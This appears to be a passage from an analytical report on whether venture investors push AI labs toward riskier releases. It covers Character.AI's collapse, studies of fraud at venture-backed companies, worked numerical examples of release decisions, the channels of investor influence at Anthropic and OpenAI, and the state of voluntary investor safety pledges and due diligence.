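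Character.AI eventually restricted what minors could do, but the states consider the limits incomplete and worry that a new owner could lift them. Over 2.1 million of its more than 21 million US accounts belonged to users registered as minors, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). Strict limits would have put about a tenth of its US accounts at risk, giving the company a commercial reason to delay. But none of the states' statements shows that managers delayed for this reason or that investors knew about the danger.

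Character.ai filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). Koebler reports that the company told the court its business was unsustainable even without the legal costs. The winning bidder for the chatbot service offered just over $32 million, and Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence and some other assets (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The two bids total about 5% of the 2023 valuation.

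The venture investors had probably sold their stakes before the collapse, so it is weak evidence of the market discipline that defenders of venture capital expect. In August 2024, about two months before the Florida lawsuit, Google licensed Character.AI's technology, hired its founders and reportedly bought out its investors at a valuation of about $2.5 billion. An investor who had paid the 2023 price would have made roughly two and a half times their money. If a fund can sell before the public learns of a harm, the fear of a scandal gives it much less reason to prevent the harm.

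### How often venture-backed companies face fraud claims

Four cases can't show whether venture-backed companies behave worse than others. *Venture Fraud* compares the two groups, although it covers fraud rather than injuries. It examines 4,094 companies that went public from 2002 onwards and counts class actions alleging fraud that began within two years of the listing, excluding those that judges dismissed. Among venture-backed companies, 8.6% faced such lawsuits, compared with 3.4% of the rest.

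Some of that gap arises because venture-backed companies grow faster and work in different industries. After the researchers controlled for industry, year, size and growth, venture-backed companies were still 4.4 percentage points more likely to face a suit, a difference equal to 54% of the average rate. They chose newly listed companies because these face similar disclosure rules and scrutiny, so fraud is about equally likely to be discovered whoever funded the company. A lawsuit does not prove fraud, however, since companies sometimes settle to avoid the cost of a trial.

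Founders inclined to cheat might be more likely to seek venture money. To test this, the researchers compared companies from states where venture money was plentiful when they were founded with companies from states where it was scarce. Local supply affects a founder's chance of getting venture money but probably not the founder's honesty. The gap remained in this comparison. But plentiful money may also make investors less careful about whom they fund, so the test doesn't show that investors pressed anyone to cheat.

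The gap came almost entirely from the years after 2012. Between 2002 and 2012 it was too small to rule out chance. Venture-backed companies are therefore probably riskier because of something that has changed, such as founders' growing power or the larger number of investors in each company.

The researchers then looked for warning signs among almost 79,000 venture-backed companies, 519 of which had faced fraud allegations. The table shows how much each feature raised or lowered the likelihood that a fraud would begin.

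| Feature of the company | Change in the likelihood of fraud |
|---|---|
| Founders control the board | 88% higher |
| Investors' ownership is 10% higher | 22% lower |
| One more investor | 8.4% higher |
| Share of investors who are not independent venture firms is 10 percentage points higher | 8.4% higher |
| Valuation is 10% higher | 28% higher |

The first two rows show that fraud was less common where investors had more power. This suggests that investors usually restrain founders, contrary to critics who think they push reluctant founders into misconduct. The last row supports the critics. The researchers think founders of highly valued companies may cheat to meet investors' expectations, although such companies also attract more lawsuits. These findings are all correlations, but they suggest that the risk of misconduct is highest when a company has a high valuation and a founder whom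 nobody can overrule.

*Venture Fraud* leaves out bribery, labour violations and personal misconduct, and it does not count accidents. Its figures can't replace a comparison of injuries or safety violations, which would answer the question much more directly. Portland State University's *New PSU study spotlights the dark side of venture capitalist funding* is a little more relevant because it describes research on how responsibly venture-backed and other companies behave. But the venture-backed companies in that research also had lower sales and profit margins, so a shortage of money could partly explain a worse record. Responsible behaviour also covers much more than product safety.

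### Why investors may not look closely

Legal scholars have suggested why oversight of private companies is weak. *Venture Fraud* draws on work by Elizabeth Pollman and others, who argue that investors who joined a startup at different times and on different terms want different things and struggle to act together.

A fund with a small stake in a company has less reason to pay for safety. Suppose an independent check of a product costs $1 million and has a 10% chance of finding a fault that would otherwise cost the shareholders $500 million. The check is worth an average of $50 million to the shareholders together. A fund that owns 1% of the company gains only $500,000 of that, so it won't pay for the check alone, while a fund that owns 10% gains $5 million and would.

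Shareholders in a private company also find it harder to sue. Investors in a listed company can sue as a group because courts presume that they all relied on a market price that reflected the company's false statements. A judge refused to apply this presumption to Theranos because its shares did not trade in an efficient market. Fewer than 3% of the securities class actions in the researchers' data involved private companies.

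Some investors may also prefer not to monitor startups closely. Matthew Wansley and Brian Broughman theorize that investors promise founders lenient treatment in return for riskier plans, which would give investors a reason to accept weak oversight. *Venture Fraud* similarly argues that investors who care mainly about huge successes may tolerate some fraud in pursuit of them. They will tolerate more fraud than is good for society if patients or other outsiders bear part of the harm.

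Founders' careers seem to suffer little after an alleged fraud comes to light. These founders went on to start about as many new venture-backed companies as similar founders with clean records. Venture firms may suffer more. The same study cites research on listings up to 2005, which found that venture firms lost reputation after companies they had taken public turned out to have committed fraud.

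### Old companies and famous failures

Companies that never needed venture capital have also hidden dangerous defects. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could cheat emissions tests. Boeing rushed to develop the 737 MAX to compete with a new model from Airbus. Two crashes of the aircraft killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had misled the US aviation regulator about a flight control system.

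These examples show that competition can endanger the public even without venture funding. Venture funding could still increase the danger, just as smoking raises the risk of lung cancer even though people who never smoked also get it. The only way to tell is to compare how often companies with and without venture funding endanger the public.

Famous failures are a poor guide to whether venture-backed startups cause harm more often than other young companies. Suppose there are 1,000 companies in each group, and 20 in each seriously harm someone. Reporters investigate ten of the venture-backed cases, because those companies are better known, and two of the others. Ten of the twelve scandals the public hears about then involve venture money, even though both groups cause harm at the same rate.

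Investigators also examine only the decisions that precede accidents. If 50 companies stop putting a second person in their test cars and one company's car kills a pedestrian, investigators will study that company. They may learn why it dropped the safeguard, but not how often dropping it leads to a death. To connect the decision to investors, a researcher would also need to find companies that kept the safeguard and check whether their investors were more patient.

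The bias can also go in the opposite direction, because the public never hears about faults that a company successfully hides, and private companies have more opportunity to hide them. People also wouldn't notice if an investor quietly persuaded a founder to delay a dangerous product.

### What the cases suggest about AI labs

The leading AI labs share several of the warning signs in *Venture Fraud*. For example, Anthropic's co-founders hold a majority of its votes, its investors include many cloud companies and sovereign funds, and its valuation rose very quickly in a booming market. But the average company in that part of the study had raised $3.6 million. Anthropic had raised more than 30,000 times as much by mid-2026, and it gets far more attention from journalists and officials. Detected fraud also began in fewer than one in a thousand companies in an average year, so even an 88% increase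 would leave it uncommon.

Uber's experience in Tempe is more useful for showing how a company comes to drop a safeguard. Managers wanted to run more tests, and a new tablet seemed to make the second operator unnecessary, so they could remove that person without deciding that safety didn't matter. They also assumed that the remaining operator would stay alert, which is hard when supervising a machine that rarely needs help. A lab could drop a human reviewer for the same reasons once its software seemed good enough.

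The Cruise case suggests that an outsider should check whether officials learned the most important fact, because a company can intend to give them the full evidence and still leave them unaware of it, as Cruise did with its video. The Character.AI case suggests checking when investors sold, which matters as much as the final loss. Anthropic's early backers will be able to sell once their lock-ups end, and those who do would have less to lose from harm discovered years later.

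None of the four cases gives a probability that a lab will cause a disaster. People could also recognise the harms and trace each one to a single company, and in Uber's case the engineers could stop and make repairs. People who fear the most capable AI systems worry about damage that would spread too fast for engineers to do the same.

The cases also leave the question about investors mostly unanswered, even where the evidence is good. The NTSB interviewed Uber's staff and studied video from inside the car. It learned why the car no longer had a second operator, but it did not try to find out what Uber's board or shareholders had asked for.

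## Whether investor pressure reaches release and safety decisions at frontier labs

After training a model, a frontier lab must decide whether to release it immediately or test it longer. Investors could affect that decision by voting, by attaching conditions to their funding, or because the lab knows it will soon need more money. But a lab's owners can have a reason to prefer an early release even if no investor contacts the managers.

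### A release decision in numbers

Suppose a lab can release a new model now or spend three more months testing it. If the model succeeds, the lab's owners gain $100 billion. A serious accident would do $500 billion of harm to other people, who would recover almost nothing because the lab has so few other assets.

| | Release now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the $100 billion prize | 10% | 8% |
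| Chance of the $500 billion harm | 1% | 0.2% |
| Average prize | $10 billion | $8 billion |
| Average harm | $5 billion | $1 billion |
| Prize minus harm | $5 billion | $7 billion |

Releasing now is worth $10 billion to the owners on average, while waiting is worth $8 billion because a rival may win the prize first, so the owners prefer to release. They would also lose the prize if there were an accident, but that risk only lowers the value of releasing to $9.9 billion. Society also bears the harm from an accident, so it is $2 billion better off on average if the lab waits.

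The table omits the model's value to everyone else. If other people also gain $100 billion when the model succeeds, both choices are worth $15 billion on average, and if they gain more, society should prefer the early release too. This is Marc Andreessen's argument about what people lose through delay. People who fear advanced AI would reply that $500 billion is far too low an estimate of the harm. If the harm were $5 trillion, other people would have to gain $1.9 trillion from a success for the early release to be worth the risk.

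A founder or a cloud company that cared only about its own return would make the same choice as a venture fund. Waiting costs the owners $2 billion on average and makes an accident 0.8 percentage points less likely, so they would wait only if an accident cost them more than $250 billion. A new lab has far less than that to lose, but Anthropic, which was worth $1.5 trillion at its listing, could lose that much if courts made it pay or its customers left. Limited liability therefore distorts a lab's decisions less as the lab becomes more valuable, unless the possible harm grows just as fast.

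Unlike other owners, a fund with many investments can ignore the chance of failure. If an early release offered an 8% chance of $100 billion and waiting guaranteed $8 billion, the fund would still choose the early release, while a founder whose entire wealth is in the lab would almost certainly wait.

Owning shares across the economy can also make an investor more cautious. An investor that owns 1% of the lab gains $20 million on average from the early release, but if it also holds shares across the economy that bear 1% of the harm, it loses $40 million. A pension fund or sovereign wealth fund might be in this position. A fund that owns only startups is less exposed, unless the accident damages the AI industry as a whole.

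### Whether customers or insurers can make owners more careful

Customers can supply some of the missing caution. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that sells an AI model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. The agencies pay for such mistakes, and competition leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profit. The AI company may invest too little because it can't charge the agencies for the full benefit. The analysis covers profit-seeking companies but not venture investors. It also excludes catastrophes, so it supports the defenders' faith in market discipline only for everyday errors.

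Insurance could deal with larger accidents. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that AI companies may lack the assets to pay for the harm they cause, and that a race for market share and overconfident founders make the problem worse. An insurer that covered the full $500 billion in the example would have to charge $5 billion for the early release and $1 billion for the later one. After paying the premium, the owners would expect to keep $5 billion if they released early and $7 billion if they waited, so they would wait, as society would prefer.

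Insurance can also make a company careless, since the insurer pays for accidents. It improves safety only if the insurer checks what the company does and charges more for riskier decisions. Trout wants governments to require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialised insurer that the developers own together. His employer is in the AI insurance business and so has an interest in the idea.

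The main obstacle is the size of the possible loss. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). If insurers in the example would cover only $100 billion, the owners would compare $9 billion with $7.8 billion and still release early.

### Six ways to influence a lab

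These incentives explain what investors want, but investors also need a way to influence a lab's decisions. The table lists six possible channels, with a grade for the evidence on each. An effect is documented if public records or consistent reports show it, plausible if the incentive is clear and some evidence fits, and unsupported if there is no good evidence for it.

| Channel | Influence on a lab or its rules | Effect on a release or safety test |
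|---|---|---|
| Votes and board seats | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Conditions on money | Documented | Plausible |
| Pressure to reinstate Sam Altman | Documented | Unsupported |
| Staff shares | Documented | Plausible |
| Anticipation of the next funding round | Plausible | Plausible |
| Political spending by venture firms | Documented | Plausible |

None of the six has a documented effect on a release. This is partly because outsiders know little about these decisions, since a manager who shortens a test to please investors is unlikely to disclose it.

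### Votes and board seats

Outside investors have little voting influence at Anthropic, because the founders' special share keeps 50.1% of the votes however many new shares the company issues. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if most of the founders can't agree how to use the share, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share disappears if the group that holds it has fewer than three founders for 90 days. Outside shareholders could therefore gain significant power if the founders disagreed or left.

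Weinberg and Pau (2026) reported in August, in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, that the extra votes for Anthropic's founders were meant to help protect them from outside shareholders. The founders evidently thought pressure from those shareholders was likely enough to guard against.

Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, reports that the trust directly elects three of the seven directors and other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, which would give it a majority, but a board committee that the founders are expected to control must agree. The law professor Stavros Gadinis told Ortutay that the trustees can't dictate everyday decisions and may be unable to remove a majority of the directors.

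AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised the concern that investors could overrule the trust, before Anthropic had published its terms. In June, Fortune (2026) described an academic paper arguing that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the arrangement. After reading the October prospectus, however, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. They own a great deal of stock, but they are insiders rather than venture investors.

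Outside shareholders would also struggle to enforce the trust's terms in court. According to Sharma (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, they would need to hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year before the case and throughout it. This limits investors who want more caution as well as those who want less.

OpenAI's investors have never had formal control either, because a nonprofit controls the company. Spark Capital gained board representation at Anthropic in 2023, but one director can't order a release. The case for investor influence therefore depends on what Gad Weiss calls informal control.

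### Conditions on money

Weiss uses a hypothetical startup to show how a threat to withhold money could affect even managers who care only about the public. Such managers control the startup, which is developing its first product. A safety feature would raise the product's value to society by 10, but the startup is short of cash, and its investor will stop funding it unless it releases the product immediately, without the feature.

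| Value to society without the feature | With the feature | What the managers do under the threat | Loss to society from the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | Close the company, as they would have refused to release anyway | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Close the company instead of releasing a harmful product | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Release the product without the feature | 10 |

In the last row, the managers give in because an imperfect product is better for society than none, so giving in doesn't prove they were insincere about safety. The example is hypothetical, and the threat works only if the startup can't find the money elsewhere.

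The best evidence that investors attach important conditions to their money comes from OpenAI. According to press reports, investors in its $6.6 billion round of October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. In March 2025, SoftBank agreed to lead a round of up to $40 billion, which could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025.

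Investors got less than OpenAI first proposed. The original plan would have moved control from the nonprofit to the business, but the nonprofit kept control after critics, including three Nobel laureates, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the plan. An expert quoted by Fortune would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to loosen their agreement if its structure makes a stock market listing difficult.

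The investors did get the cap on their profits removed. For OpenAI's first backers, it had been 100 times the money they invested. A low enough cap should make owners more careful. In the release example, owners whose share of the prize was capped at $20 billion would lose only $400 million on average by waiting, so they would wait if an accident cost them more than $50 billion. Without the cap, that threshold is $250 billion.

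Weiss doubts that this works in practice, partly because cloud companies and many other investors in AI companies profit in other ways. Corporate investors took part in deals that supplied 89.7% of the money for generative AI startups in 2023. In a survey of 79 corporate venture arms, only 11% put financial returns ahead of strategic aims.

He also argues that a cap can make owners oppose safety work that would pay off only later. Suppose an investor owns half of a lab worth $100 billion, and the cap limits the investor's share to $50 billion. Extra safety work is equally likely to raise the lab's value to $160 billion, by winning customers' trust, or cut it to $80 billion, by causing delays. Without the cap, the investor would gain $10 billion on average. The capped investor can gain nothing and has an even chance of losing $10 billion. But this argument doesn't apply to safety work that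 mainly prevents losses, since a capped investor still wants to avoid those.

Weiss points out that if investors did press for the restructuring, as reported, they must have cared about OpenAI's profit cap, which some critics thought was too high to affect anyone. OpenAI's two funding rounds show that investors influenced how the company divides its profits, but they don't show an investor asking for an earlier release or a shorter test.

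Anthropic has accepted conditions too. Amazon has committed up to $33 billion, with some instalments dependent on milestones, according to *Anthropic's S-1*, a blog post by Augment, a marketplace for private shares. Milestones based on revenue or computing use would reward speed, but milestones based on reliability might discourage it. Amazon is a strategic investor, so its conditions are weak evidence about venture funds.

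### Sam Altman's return and the staff's shares

When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft announced that he would lead a new AI team there, and almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. Some investors considered writing their shares down to zero. Weiss counts four directors who had supported the dismissal, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who later changed his mind. Three of the four lost their seats after Altman returned.

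The episode shows the power of investors and staff, but it is much weaker evidence about safety decisions, because the directors said Altman had not been consistently candid with them, and they did not cite a dangerous release. Later directors who saw board members lose their seats within five days might hesitate to oppose a chief executive over a safety test, but nobody has shown that this happened.

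The staff had money at stake. OpenAI was arranging for the venture firm Thrive Capital to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. If delaying a model cut the value of the shares by 5%, an employee with $2 million of them would lose $100,000, whether or not any investor complained. But employees had other reasons to support Altman, including loyalty and the fear that the company would collapse.

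Employees with valuable shares don't always want faster AI development. Many of the lab employees who signed the July 2026 statement on slowing AI probably owned shares that a slowdown could make less valuable. But signing a statement is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying one's own product, so their signatures don't show how they would vote on a particular release.

### The next funding round

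How much the next funding round affects a release decision depends on how long the lab could operate without new money. Sharma suggests that, before approving a launch, boards ask their finance chief what a 90-day delay would cost, so that a pause is not a financial shock.

Anthropic could probably afford to delay a release. According to Mowshowitz, it had raised $141 billion before its listing and still had $131 billion in cash, and its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. If a delay cost a fifth of that revenue, Anthropic would lose about $3.4 billion, less than 3% of its cash. It still needs its revenue to grow, because it has roughly $800 billion in computing commitments, but it does not need to please investors now to pay next quarter's bills.

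OpenAI is in a weaker position, since the $20 billion it was seeking in late 2026 would last it less than five months. If labs cut their testing to prepare for funding rounds, one would expect to see it at OpenAI.

Older evidence about OpenAI's testing mostly concerns pressure from rivals. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety tests from months to days, and that people familiar with the work attributed this to competitive pressure. OpenAI had announced its $40 billion round less than two weeks earlier, so it had willing investors, but it may still have felt it had to justify the price they paid.

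Gan's economic model of an AI race allows a rough comparison of rivalry and impatience. In his main scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common limit on research, they would take 69 months. The chance of catastrophe is 75% with the race and about 4% with the limit. These numbers follow from assumptions about a possible future and are not forecasts.

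At racing speed in this model, each extra month of delay would lower the total hazard, a measure of accumulated danger, by 0.083. The labs will keep racing only if a month's speed is worth at least that much to them. Gan assumes that they discount future gains by 0.25% a month, or about 3% a year. Each of the three labs counts only a third of the shared danger, which triples the effect of this impatience, so it accounts for 0.0075 of the 0.083. Gan attributes the rest, about nine tenths, to the contest for commercial leadership.

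Venture investors are usually less patient than that. A fund that hopes to earn 25% a year discounts the future by about 1.9% a month. Tripling this gives about 0.056, roughly two thirds of what the race requires. A lab that fully adopted its investors' impatience would have a strong reason to hurry even without a prize for being first. Labs probably don't adopt it fully, especially when founders control the votes, but the calculation shows that Gan's result depends on assuming patient owners.

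### Political spending by venture firms

Venture investors can also influence the rules that apply to every lab. Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and could have made them liable for some catastrophic harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In August 2025 the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a group of political committees that began with more than $100 million. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill.

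The release example shows why such spending can make financial sense. If a law made the owners pay for all the harm, they would wait and expect $7 billion instead of $9.9 billion. Avoiding the law is worth $2.9 billion to them on this one decision, about thirty times the group's initial funds. The backers may also sincerely believe that the laws would do more harm than good.

The spending is public, but its effect is hard to measure. OpenAI, Google and Meta also criticised SB 1047, so Newsom might have vetoed it without the venture firms. California passed a narrower AI safety law a year later, and New York enacted a weakened version of Bores's bill in December 2025. Anthropic's venture backers did not prevent it from supporting the California law, or from giving $20 million in February 2026 to a group that favours AI regulation.

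Of the six channels, this one is the most clearly connected to venture firms. It could also affect safety without anyone pressuring a particular lab, because a lab that isn't legally required to test has more freedom to release early.

### Three decisions at Anthropic

In April 2026 Anthropic held back its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix flaws in their software. On June 9 it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

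During those two months investors put $65 billion into Anthropic at more than twice its previous valuation, so the restriction did not deter them. Investor pressure may have influenced the timing of the June launch, which came eight days after the company confidentially filed to go public, when strong sales would have been useful. But the company may simply have needed until then to build the safeguards. The episode shows that a lab with eager investors can hold a model back for two months, though a lab short of cash might not have done the same.

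Anthropic also accepted a loss of business in its dispute with the Pentagon. It refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a national security risk. Nolan reports that an appeals court panel upheld the designation in September and that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

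Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value Anthropic less because it is legally required to balance profit against the public benefit, particularly after the Pentagon dispute. If so, demand from other investors outweighed this, since Anthropic sold its shares above the expected price range. Those investors may have liked its caution, or they may have only tolerated it because revenue was growing so quickly.

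Some investors see safety as part of a business's value. The analyst Rolfes said in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* that a model failure could lead to lawsuits, tighter regulation and a loss of customers' trust. An investor who sees safety this way would favour tests that help avoid these consequences, but not necessarily tests for harms the company would never have to pay for.

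The third decision fits the critics' account better. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, used to commit the company to pausing training if a model crossed certain thresholds before adequate safeguards were ready. In February 2026 Anthropic turned some of the policy's commitments into public goals, according to *Longitudinal review*, an anonymous website critical of the company. According to *the trust*, an anonymous blog post, Anthropic would now stop only if it was leading the AI race and the risk of catastrophe was material.

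Neither account of Anthropic's policy change names investors as a reason, although the company raised $30 billion in the same month. *the trust* lists confusion about the thresholds, political hostility to regulation, and the need for the whole industry to adopt the strictest measures together. It also cites Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky, who said the old commitment had put teams under pressure to understate what their models could do. Rivalry with other labs explains the new condition more directly than investor pressure does, because the condition refers to Anthropic's place in the AI race. The trust did not gain its board majority until April, after the policy had changed.

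Anthropic's current policy gives the chief executive and a designated safety officer the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. If the company wants to proceed mainly because other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and the trust must both approve. Sharma considers this a real safeguard but asks what would happen if the board and the trust disagreed with management while a delay was costing money.

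In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company told investors that it would not slow down unilaterally, beyond giving outside evaluators access. It also said it would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to speed up its own research. Gan's model partly supports the decision not to slow down alone, since in the model rivals slow down only a little when one lab does, and most of the danger remains. But Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal business. If he is right, the company adjusted what it said about safety to suit prospective shareholders.

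## Whether investors' own safety commitments change anything

Some venture firms have promised to use their influence to make AI companies more careful. These promises are voluntary, and a fund that keeps its promise may lose a popular deal to a fund that never made one.

### The commitments of November 2023

The US nonprofit Responsible Innovation Labs published a set of Responsible AI commitments on November 14, 2023. Hemant Taneja, who runs the venture firm General Catalyst, co-founded the nonprofit. Axios (2023) reported that US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo joined the launch and that 35 investors had signed. The signatories included General Catalyst, Insight Partners, Lux Capital and SoftBank's investment arm. By February 2024, more than 100 venture funds and other technology businesses had signed, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

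The five commitments cover a company's internal rules for AI, openness about its systems, forecasts of risks and benefits, testing, and ongoing improvement. Investors promised only to make "reasonable efforts" to foster responsible practices, consult the commitments when examining AI deals, and encourage their companies to adopt them. A fund could keep that promise and still invest in a startup that had rejected all five.

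Earlier descriptions of the commitments sounded stricter. In October, Fortune (2023) wrote that signatories would agree to disclose safety evaluations, and Responsible Innovation Labs had called its planned guide an "accountability mechanism". But Axios' *VC firms working with D.C. to "self-regulate" AI startup investing* (2023) explained that the plan was meant more to shape companies' culture than to force them to comply, since a single venture firm rarely controls a company. Investors also hoped to head off government regulation, according to the article, whereas a Commerce Department official it quoted called the commitments "a bridge to regulation".

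Others in the industry mocked the signatories. Ben's Bites' *Responsible Innovation Lab* reported a social media joke that someone had published a list of investors "to not raise from". The newsletter itself complained of vague definitions, a limiting approach to testing and too little optimism about technology. The Information described "a loud chorus of jeers" from other venture capitalists at Taneja's belief that technology can both benefit society and earn strong returns.

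Responsible Innovation Labs still has funding, but the commitments look dormant. The nonprofit raised $2.49 million and spent $1.14 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Responsible Innovation Labs Inc*, and the Ford Foundation gave it $500,000 for March 2025 to December 2026. Its 2024 tax filing, reproduced by Siviq, lists training for founders, research and meetings but not the commitments. In December 2025, the newest item on its newsletter's list of resources was from June, and none of the items updated the commitments.

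Other investors have made similar promises. In March 2024, Ron Conway and his firm SV Angel published an open letter about building better AI. TechTarget criticised the letter for lacking practical steps. Paladin Capital Group's *Investment Principles and Commitments on Trust, Safety, and Security* is more demanding and includes "vigorous" monitoring for as long as a fund holds its shares, but it is also voluntary.

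The newest pledges come from technology companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of September 2026, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia also own shares in frontier labs, so some strategic investors have made safety promises, but those promises cover their own conduct rather than their investments.

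### What a serious safety check would involve

Due diligence is the checking investors do before they buy shares. Suppose a fund wants to put $10 million into a startup whose AI agent repairs faults in companies' computer networks. The same agent might help a criminal break into those networks.

The fund would first ask what the agent could do in the wrong hands, which tests it has failed, and who at the startup can stop a release. Lowenstein Sandler expected investors who signed the 2023 commitments to ask for risk forecasts, detailed testing plans, evidence of internal oversight, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

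Radical Ventures, a venture firm that invests only in AI, has published the tool it uses for this stage. *Underwriting Responsible AI*, by Morris and Rosenberg, explains that the tool scores each possible threat by its likelihood and consequences, and suggests ways to reduce it. The investors can then make sure the startup has enough money for those precautions. The tool guides a discussion but doesn't specify when the fund should decline to invest.

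Risk scores that multiply likelihood by damage can hide the worst dangers. If a fund rates each from 1 to 5, a frequent nuisance (5 × 1) and a rare catastrophe (1 × 5) both score 5. A fund worried about catastrophes would need a separate rule for them, such as refusing to invest until the startup has dealt with any threat that scores 5 for damage.

Next, someone outside the startup should test the agent, because its founders want the money and the fund's partners may not understand the technology. Amnesty International's *Silicon Shadows* (2023) recommends independent audits of systems that carry a significant risk of human rights abuses. A shared tester may become available for the most capable models. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test models before release.

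AI rounds can close within days, which may be too fast for a proper test. In that case, the fund could pay $6 million at once and the other $4 million after the tester reports to the board. The second payment should depend on the startup completing the test, not passing it. If a bad result cost the company $4 million, its staff would have a reason to hide problems from the tester.

The contract must also say exactly what the startup has promised. Amnesty International wants term sheets, the short documents that set out a deal's main terms, to include a commitment to respect human rights. A court or board could more easily enforce a narrower promise, such as giving directors the test results 14 days before each major release.

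Somebody has to read those results after the investment. *Reimagining Investment* (2025), by BSR, a business group that advises on sustainability, says investors with a board seat should make sure the board oversees human rights risks. A fund without a seat would need a contractual right to the same information. Amnesty International goes further and asks funds to require their companies to publish yearly reports.

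Finally, the fund needs a reason to act if the startup breaks its promise. Suppose the stake is now worth $30 million on paper, and the startup releases a new version without the agreed test. A public complaint that cut the share price by a fifth would cost the fund $6 million. If skipping the test adds one percentage point to the chance of an accident that wipes out the company, staying silent would cost the fund $300,000 on average.

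A penalty agreed in advance, such as an automatic stop to further payments, would help, but the fund could still waive it. Requiring the fund to tell its limited partners about every waiver would make waiving the penalty harder. Amnesty International recommends selling the shares if nothing else works. Selling ends the fund's involvement but may pass the shares to a buyer who cares less about safety.

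### What surveys of venture firms found

Amnesty International has twice examined how venture firms check for human rights risks. Its 2021 survey covered the 50 largest venture firms and three accelerators (programmes that train and invest in very young startups). According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 41 of these organisations were from the United States, six from Europe and six from China. Only one of the 53 had checks that might meet the United Nations' standards for business, and Amnesty found no evidence of any human rights checks at 44.

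The 2023 survey, conducted with the Resource Centre, focused on generative AI. The researchers chose the ten largest venture firms with at least one investment in the field, plus two accelerators. They sent detailed letters in May and followed up in November. None of the twelve replied, so the researchers scored each from its public documents.

Eight questions covered public commitments, formal policies, checks before investing and help for companies afterwards. Investors earned two points for each practice in place and one for each on the way. Nine of the twelve investors scored 0 out of 16, including Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, Lightspeed, Bessemer and Founders Fund. The accelerator Techstars scored 12, Insight Partners 8 and General Catalyst 6. Insight and General Catalyst earned some of their points by signing the 2023 commitments.

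A score of 0 means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a firm that asks hard questions privately could still score 0. A high score doesn't prove that a firm has ever acted on its policy. The survey also dealt mainly with privacy, discrimination and similar harms, so a fund could be good at checking for those while knowing little about catastrophic risks.

A firm's policies may also be a poor guide to what it funds. In a student review of four large venture firms, Adekoya (2025) found that few had public AI safety policies. Yet Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia both backed Safe Superintelligence, a lab whose stated purpose is to develop very powerful AI safely. Their investments may reflect concern about safety or confidence in a famous founder.

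A fund that refused, repriced or left an AI deal because of safety would be much better evidence than a policy. These surveys covered policies rather than individual deals, so they can't show how often this happens. Refusals are also hard to observe because funds usually decline in private, and a fund worried about safety may say the price is too high. Character.AI's investors reportedly left in 2024, but they made a profit when Google bought them out, so their exit doesn't show that they objected to anything.

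Repricing would probably do little for the public even if it were common. If a startup has an extra 1% chance of an accident that makes its shares worthless, a fund protecting only its own money would ask for a discount of about 1%, which founders would hardly notice.

### The cost of asking hard questions

Suppose several funds each want to invest $10 million in the network-repair startup and expect to get back $30 million on average, a gain of $20 million. One fund insists on an outside test, and that requirement creates a 20% chance that the founders choose another investor, which costs the fund an average of $4 million. If the test makes a ruinous accident one percentage point less likely, it protects at most $300,000 of the fund's expected $30 million.

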